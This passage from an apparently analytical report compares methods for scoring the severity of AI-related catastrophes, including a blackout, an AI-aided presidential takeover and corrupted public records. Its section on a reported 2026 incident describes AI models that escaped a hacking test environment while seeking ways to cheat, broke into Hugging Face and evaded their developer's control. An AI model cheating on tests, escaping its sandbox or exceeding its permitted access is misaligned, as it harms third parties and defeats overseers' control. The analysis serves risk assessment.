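Scenario A does most of its harm at once. Even if the whole country lost power and every other essential service for three weeks, the loss would account for only about a tenth of the scenario's 6 million person-years of harm. Functional loss is therefore a poor measure of a winter blackout, and a scorer needs the death toll to judge its severity.

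Scenario B ranks last by economic loss mainly because only the first year is counted. Suppose B's losses grow steadily from 1% of output in the first year to 10% in the fifteenth, about the gap in income per person that Funke, Schularick and Trebesch found 15 years after a populist took office. Ignoring growth and discounting, these losses total about $2.5 trillion. If C's losses shrink in step with its loss of function, they total about $785 billion. The ranking by economic loss is then B, C, A, the same as by functional loss. A president who seizes power may do more or less economic damage than an elected populist, so the $2.5 trillion is only a rough guide.

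A scorer who wants one number can convert everything into years of life. At forty years lost per death, the deaths cost 160,000 years in A, 100,000 in C and 1,200 in B. She then has to decide how bad a person-year of lost function is, leaving out any deaths it causes, because she has already counted those. The order depends on her answer:

| A person-year of lost function is as bad as losing | Worst to mildest |
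|---|---|
| Less than 4.8 hours of life | A, C, B |
| 4.8 to 5.3 hours | A, B, C |
| 5.3 to 6.3 hours | B, A, C |
| More than 6.3 hours | B, C, A |

The whole ranking can reverse if the hours of life judged equivalent to a year without some institutions change by an hour and a half. Few people could say whether such a year is as bad as losing four hours of their life or seven, so a combined score for these scenarios is fragile unless the scorer's estimate is well outside that range.

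### Where B's 30% comes from

No study has measured a 30% loss of function after a seizure of power. The figure is an average of judgements about the six functions a scorer can observe, each with the same weight:

| Function | A, average over two years | B | C, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public order | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Courts | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Transfer of power | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Payments and tax | 5% | 0% | 90% |
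| Essential services | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Reliable public information | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | 5% | 30% | 50% |

The figure for courts in B is 40%, on the assumption that judges still decide ordinary disputes freely but can no longer rule against the president or his friends. The nearest precedent is a footnote in which Stix and colleagues suggest replacing dollars with a number between 0 and 1 for how badly an event affects each person's health. But B would score close to zero on that measure, since a quiet seizure of power makes few people ill.

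Experts could disagree about the individual entries. One could put the loss in the courts at 40% and another at 15%, and neither could prove it. B would still score well above C, because with equal weights the complete loss of free elections alone gives B an average loss of at least 16.7%, or 150 million person-years over 15 years.

She could instead object that the power to remove a president, which people use every few years, shouldn't count as much as water and electricity, which they use every day. If she gives elections no weight and splits their weight among the other five functions, B falls to 144 million and C rises to 108 million. B still scores higher, but only if it lasts more than about 11 years. If she also thinks that the courts have lost only 15%, public information 10% and public order nothing, B falls to 45 million and C scores higher.

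Her best objection is that B's percentages don't measure the same thing as C's. In C, the courts can't find their files and benefits don't arrive, while in B every court sits and every statistic is published on schedule. B would therefore score zero on measures of breakdown alone. Its 270 million person-years come entirely from capture, and putting them on the same scale as stopped services assumes that a captured function is as bad as a stopped one.

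The scorer can express this objection as a threshold, since B scores higher than C as long as a year of captured function is more than a third as bad as a year of stopped function. Someone who values accountable government in itself will probably accept that, but someone who cares only about welfare and expects the president to govern competently may not. The 30% is defensible as a stated judgement, but if the scorer publishes it without the table behind it, readers have to take her political judgement on trust.

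### What happens if B ends sooner

If voters or judges remove the president after three years, B's functional loss is 0.30 × 60 million × 3, or 54 million person-years, and C leads. The two are equal at five years. These changes have different effects on the ranking:

| Change | A | B | C | Worst to mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million | 270 million | 90 million | B, C, A |
| B lasts three years | 6 million | 54 million | 90 million | C, B, A |
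| Captured functions count a quarter as much as stopped ones | 6 million | 68 million | 90 million | C, B, A |
| C takes 20 years to recover | 6 million | 270 million | 300 million | C, B, A |
| Discount rate of 3.5% | 5.8 million | 210 million | 84 million | B, C, A |

The assumption of 15 years is close to the 16 that Chileans waited to elect another president after the 1973 coup, but South Korea's martial law lasted only six hours. Nobody can say where in that range a president with capable AI would fall.

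The scorer doesn't need a precise forecast to rank B and C. If B will last either three years or fifteen, its expected loss is larger than C's when the chance of fifteen is above one in six. But B's duration also affects how bad a captured function has to be for B to rank above C. It has to be more than a third as bad as a stopped one if B lasts fifteen years, and more than half as bad if B lasts ten.

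C's recovery time needs the same scrutiny, because an honest government may have no quick way to rebuild unreadable records. C overtakes B if rebuilding takes more than 18 years. A stays last in every version in the table because its functional loss is much smaller than the others'.

### The California test

A scenario either meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk or doesn't, so the definition can't rank the scenarios. It is also written for risks, while a scorer has to apply it to an event. The law makes this possible by counting harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised as a "critical safety incident", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

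Scenario A meets the definition if the agent is a frontier model. Its 4,000 deaths in one incident exceed the threshold of 50, and the agent carries out a cyberattack without human oversight. If the criminals had supervised the agent throughout, the same deaths might not count, because none of the three kinds of conduct the law lists would clearly apply.

Scenario B doesn't meet the criteria. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so B would pass the casualty threshold if 21 protesters were badly hurt. B would still not qualify, because the president directs his AI and the takeover is a long series of acts.

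Scenario C probably meets the definition, but it is the hardest to judge. The intrusion is a single incident and a cyberattack, and 2,500 deaths are far above the threshold. But statisticians can estimate 2,500 excess deaths without identifying any of the people who died, and a lawyer may struggle to connect even 51 deaths to the missing records. The $240 billion in lost output adds little to the case, because output that was never produced is not damaged property. Lost claims to benefits might count as intangible property.

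An earlier version of the bill would have made C an easier case. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its financial threshold as $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". If 10 million people each lost a $1,000 benefit in the first month, the loss would total $10 billion, and nobody would have to trace any deaths to show that the damage exceeded the threshold.

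C would also not qualify under the enacted law if the agent had belonged to the government and corrupted the records by mistake while doing its assigned work. The mistake would not be a cyberattack or a theft, and the agent might not have evaded anyone's control. The deaths and the unreadable files would be the same. This is a serious defect for a severity score, though there are reasons for a law aimed at particular dangers from frontier models to take into account how the harm came about.

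### The expert rubric

The rubric in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives these grades:

| Column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Property damage | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial loss | Already under property | No level for $30 billion | 5 |
| Human and civil rights | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Democratic norms | 1 | 4, or 5 if it counts as lock-in | 1 |
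| Highest grade | 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 |

When each scenario is scored by its highest grade, A and C tie for first, and B either ties with them or ranks below them, depending on whether fifteen years of rule counts as lock-in. The rubric can't separate A from C because both cause losses above $100 billion, and it has no higher level for the larger loss.

Scenario C scores 5 only because of its dollar loss. The rubric describes level 5 for financial loss as "economic collapse", but $240 billion is 8% of this country's yearly output, which is a deep recession. The description doesn't fit because the levels use the same dollar amounts for every country. A country with a yearly output of $50 billion could lose all of it, which would be an economic collapse, and the loss would fall in the gap between levels 4 and 5.

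C's grade also gives little indication of what went wrong. There is no column for courts or benefits, so the scorer has to record their failure under infrastructure and rights. The scorer gave infrastructure a 3 by counting the missing records as a failure of critical services. Another scorer might reasonably enter a 1, since the power stations and hospitals still work.

### The dollar formula

Using first-year figures, the formula from Stix and colleagues scores A at 76, B at 71 and C at 77. The order is C, A, B, the same as by monetary cost, because the formula only converts money to a logarithmic scale. C costs eight times as much as B but scores six points more. All three are above the boundary of 62 that separates small failures from serious ones.

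Adding $50,000 for each death, as in the playbook's pandemic estimate, changes none of these scores. Scenario A would overtake Scenario C only if the scorer valued each death at more than $60 million, far more than the Swiss government does.

The formula differs from functional loss mainly in how it treats duration. It uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so it rates B as less persistent than A, although B lasts 15 years and A lasts two. When lost output is estimated over a longer period, B scores 84, C scores 81 and A stays at 76. This order matches the functional-loss ranking, which suggests that counting losses over a short period distorts the ranking more here than measuring them in dollars does.

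Strictly, the formula does not cover B, just as it did not cover the minister's takeover. The boundary of 62 also suits C better than A, because it comes from an American threshold for cyberattacks on data. The same assessment, which Stix and colleagues cite, set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million, so an attack on a grid could count as a national event at a tenth of the loss required for an attack on records.

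| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Probably |
| Expert rubric, highest grade | 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| Dollar formula, first year | 76 | 71 | 77 |
| Dollar formula, longer estimates | 76 | 84 | 81 |
| Functional loss, in person-years | 6 million | 270 million | 90 million |

### Scoring a real incident

A scale that rates quiet takeovers as severe might also exaggerate small incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a useful check because it was alarming and drew a lot of attention.

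In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely because they were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They ran their own code on dozens of servers, took full control of at least one and obtained some private data. No one had told them to attack another company.

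The reported harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and it rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to hacking tests. The agents also read some technical records linked to search queries.

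Neither company gives a total cost. If 200 people spent three months on the response, at $500,000 a year each, their time would cost $25 million.

| Dimension | Evidence or assumption | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | None reported | 0 |
| Physical damage | None reported | 0 |
| Money | $25 million assumed | 3 on the rubric, 50 on the formula |
| Privacy | Five customer datasets and some search records | 1 or 2 on the rubric |
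| Institutions | No reported effect on courts, elections, payments or public services | 0 person-years |
| Recovery | Attackers removed within days; investigation took weeks | Short |

Functional loss passes the test easily, even under a generous assumption. If 10 million people had lost Hugging Face completely for three days, and the scorer treated it as one of the six functions, the loss would be 10 million × 1/6 × 3/365, or about 14,000 person-years. This is less than 1/400 of A's. The clearest outage in OpenAI's account affected one of its own internal software services, and OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

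The rubric does worse, giving a $25 million clean-up a 3, the same level as an accident that kills up to 99 people. OpenAI also delayed some of its training runs after the incident. If those delays cost it another $500 million, the financial grade would rise to 4, and the break-in's highest grade would match that of a national seizure of power. The dollar formula would give 59, still below the boundary for serious events. The rubric inflates the score because it takes the highest grade on a scale with unequal anchors. The scorer should list the cost of the delays separately in any case, because OpenAI chose them as a precaution.

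Under SB 53, the incident seems to meet the conduct test, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. It falls far short of the thresholds for casualties and, on the published evidence, property damage. OpenAI might still have to report it as a case of models deceiving their developer, though lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test that the agents escaped falls under the exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

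OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, grades the event as an "AI incident" and lists economic and reputational harm to business. This fits the low score but only weakly supports it, because an AI system wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view, and because the entry appeared before OpenAI had disclosed its role.

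OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", which is a claim about what such agents might do next. That claim can be right even though the incident's severity score is low. The evidence should raise a forecaster's estimate of how likely something like A or C is, but it should not raise the severity score of the incident itself. A scorer who wants to score what could have happened, such as agents altering models that hospitals and banks then download, should describe that as a separate scenario.

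The score is also provisional. Much of the evidence comes from the two companies involved, and both have reasons to play down the damage. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Abdullahi's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four more public services.

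The start date has also moved earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and tested the site as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign of a successful break-in at that stage, so the earlier start hardly affects the severity, although proof that the agents had altered widely used models would change it a great deal.

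This was an easy test for functional loss, because no public institution stopped working. The Dutch welfare affair is a harder test. If 30,000 parents lost one of the six functions entirely for eight years, the loss would be 30,000 × 1/6 × 8 = 40,000 person-years, or 1/150 of A's. That seems reasonable for a grave injustice to a small part of the population, though the total doesn't show how badly the affair hurt each family.

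### A scoring form

The form below includes scenario B as an example. A scorer should fill in the recovery range and the weights before she sees the combined result, so that she isn't tempted to adjust them to get the ranking she expected.

| Entry | What to write | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who will use the score, and for what | National planners comparing emergencies |
| Event and baseline | What happens, and what would have happened otherwise | President captures the state; otherwise, fair elections and independent courts |
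| Place, people and dates | Who is affected, and when the event starts and ends | 60 million people, from the takeover of the electoral commission until a fair election |
| **Harm profile** | | |
| Deaths and injuries | Numbers, with a range | 30 deaths; injuries not estimated |
| Physical damage | Cost of repair | None |
| Money | First year and full period, separately | $30 billion; about $2.5 trillion over 15 years |
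| Institutions | Share of each function lost, with breakdown and capture separate | All capture: elections 100%, courts 40%, public information 30%, public order 10% |
| Overlaps | Where each shared harm is entered | Lost income under money only |
| **Recovery range** | Shortest, central and longest time, and who could do the repair | 3 years, 15 years or never; judges, voters or a successor |
| Functional loss | Result for each recovery time | 54 million, 270 million, or 1.2 billion person-years at a 1.5% discount rate |
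| **Weights** | Every rate of exchange between harms | Six equal functions; capture as bad as breakdown; one person-year of lost function equals nine hours of life |
| Combined score | Optional, and always beside the profile | About 279,000 years of life in the central case |
| **Sensitivity** | Values at which the ranking changes | Behind C on functional loss if it lasts under five years, or if capture is less than a third as bad as breakdown |
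| **What would change the score** | Evidence that would raise or lower it | Lower if the president loses an election and leaves; higher if he abolishes elections or public services start to fail |
| Scorer and review date | Name, interests, and when to score again | A named panel with declared interests; review after one year |
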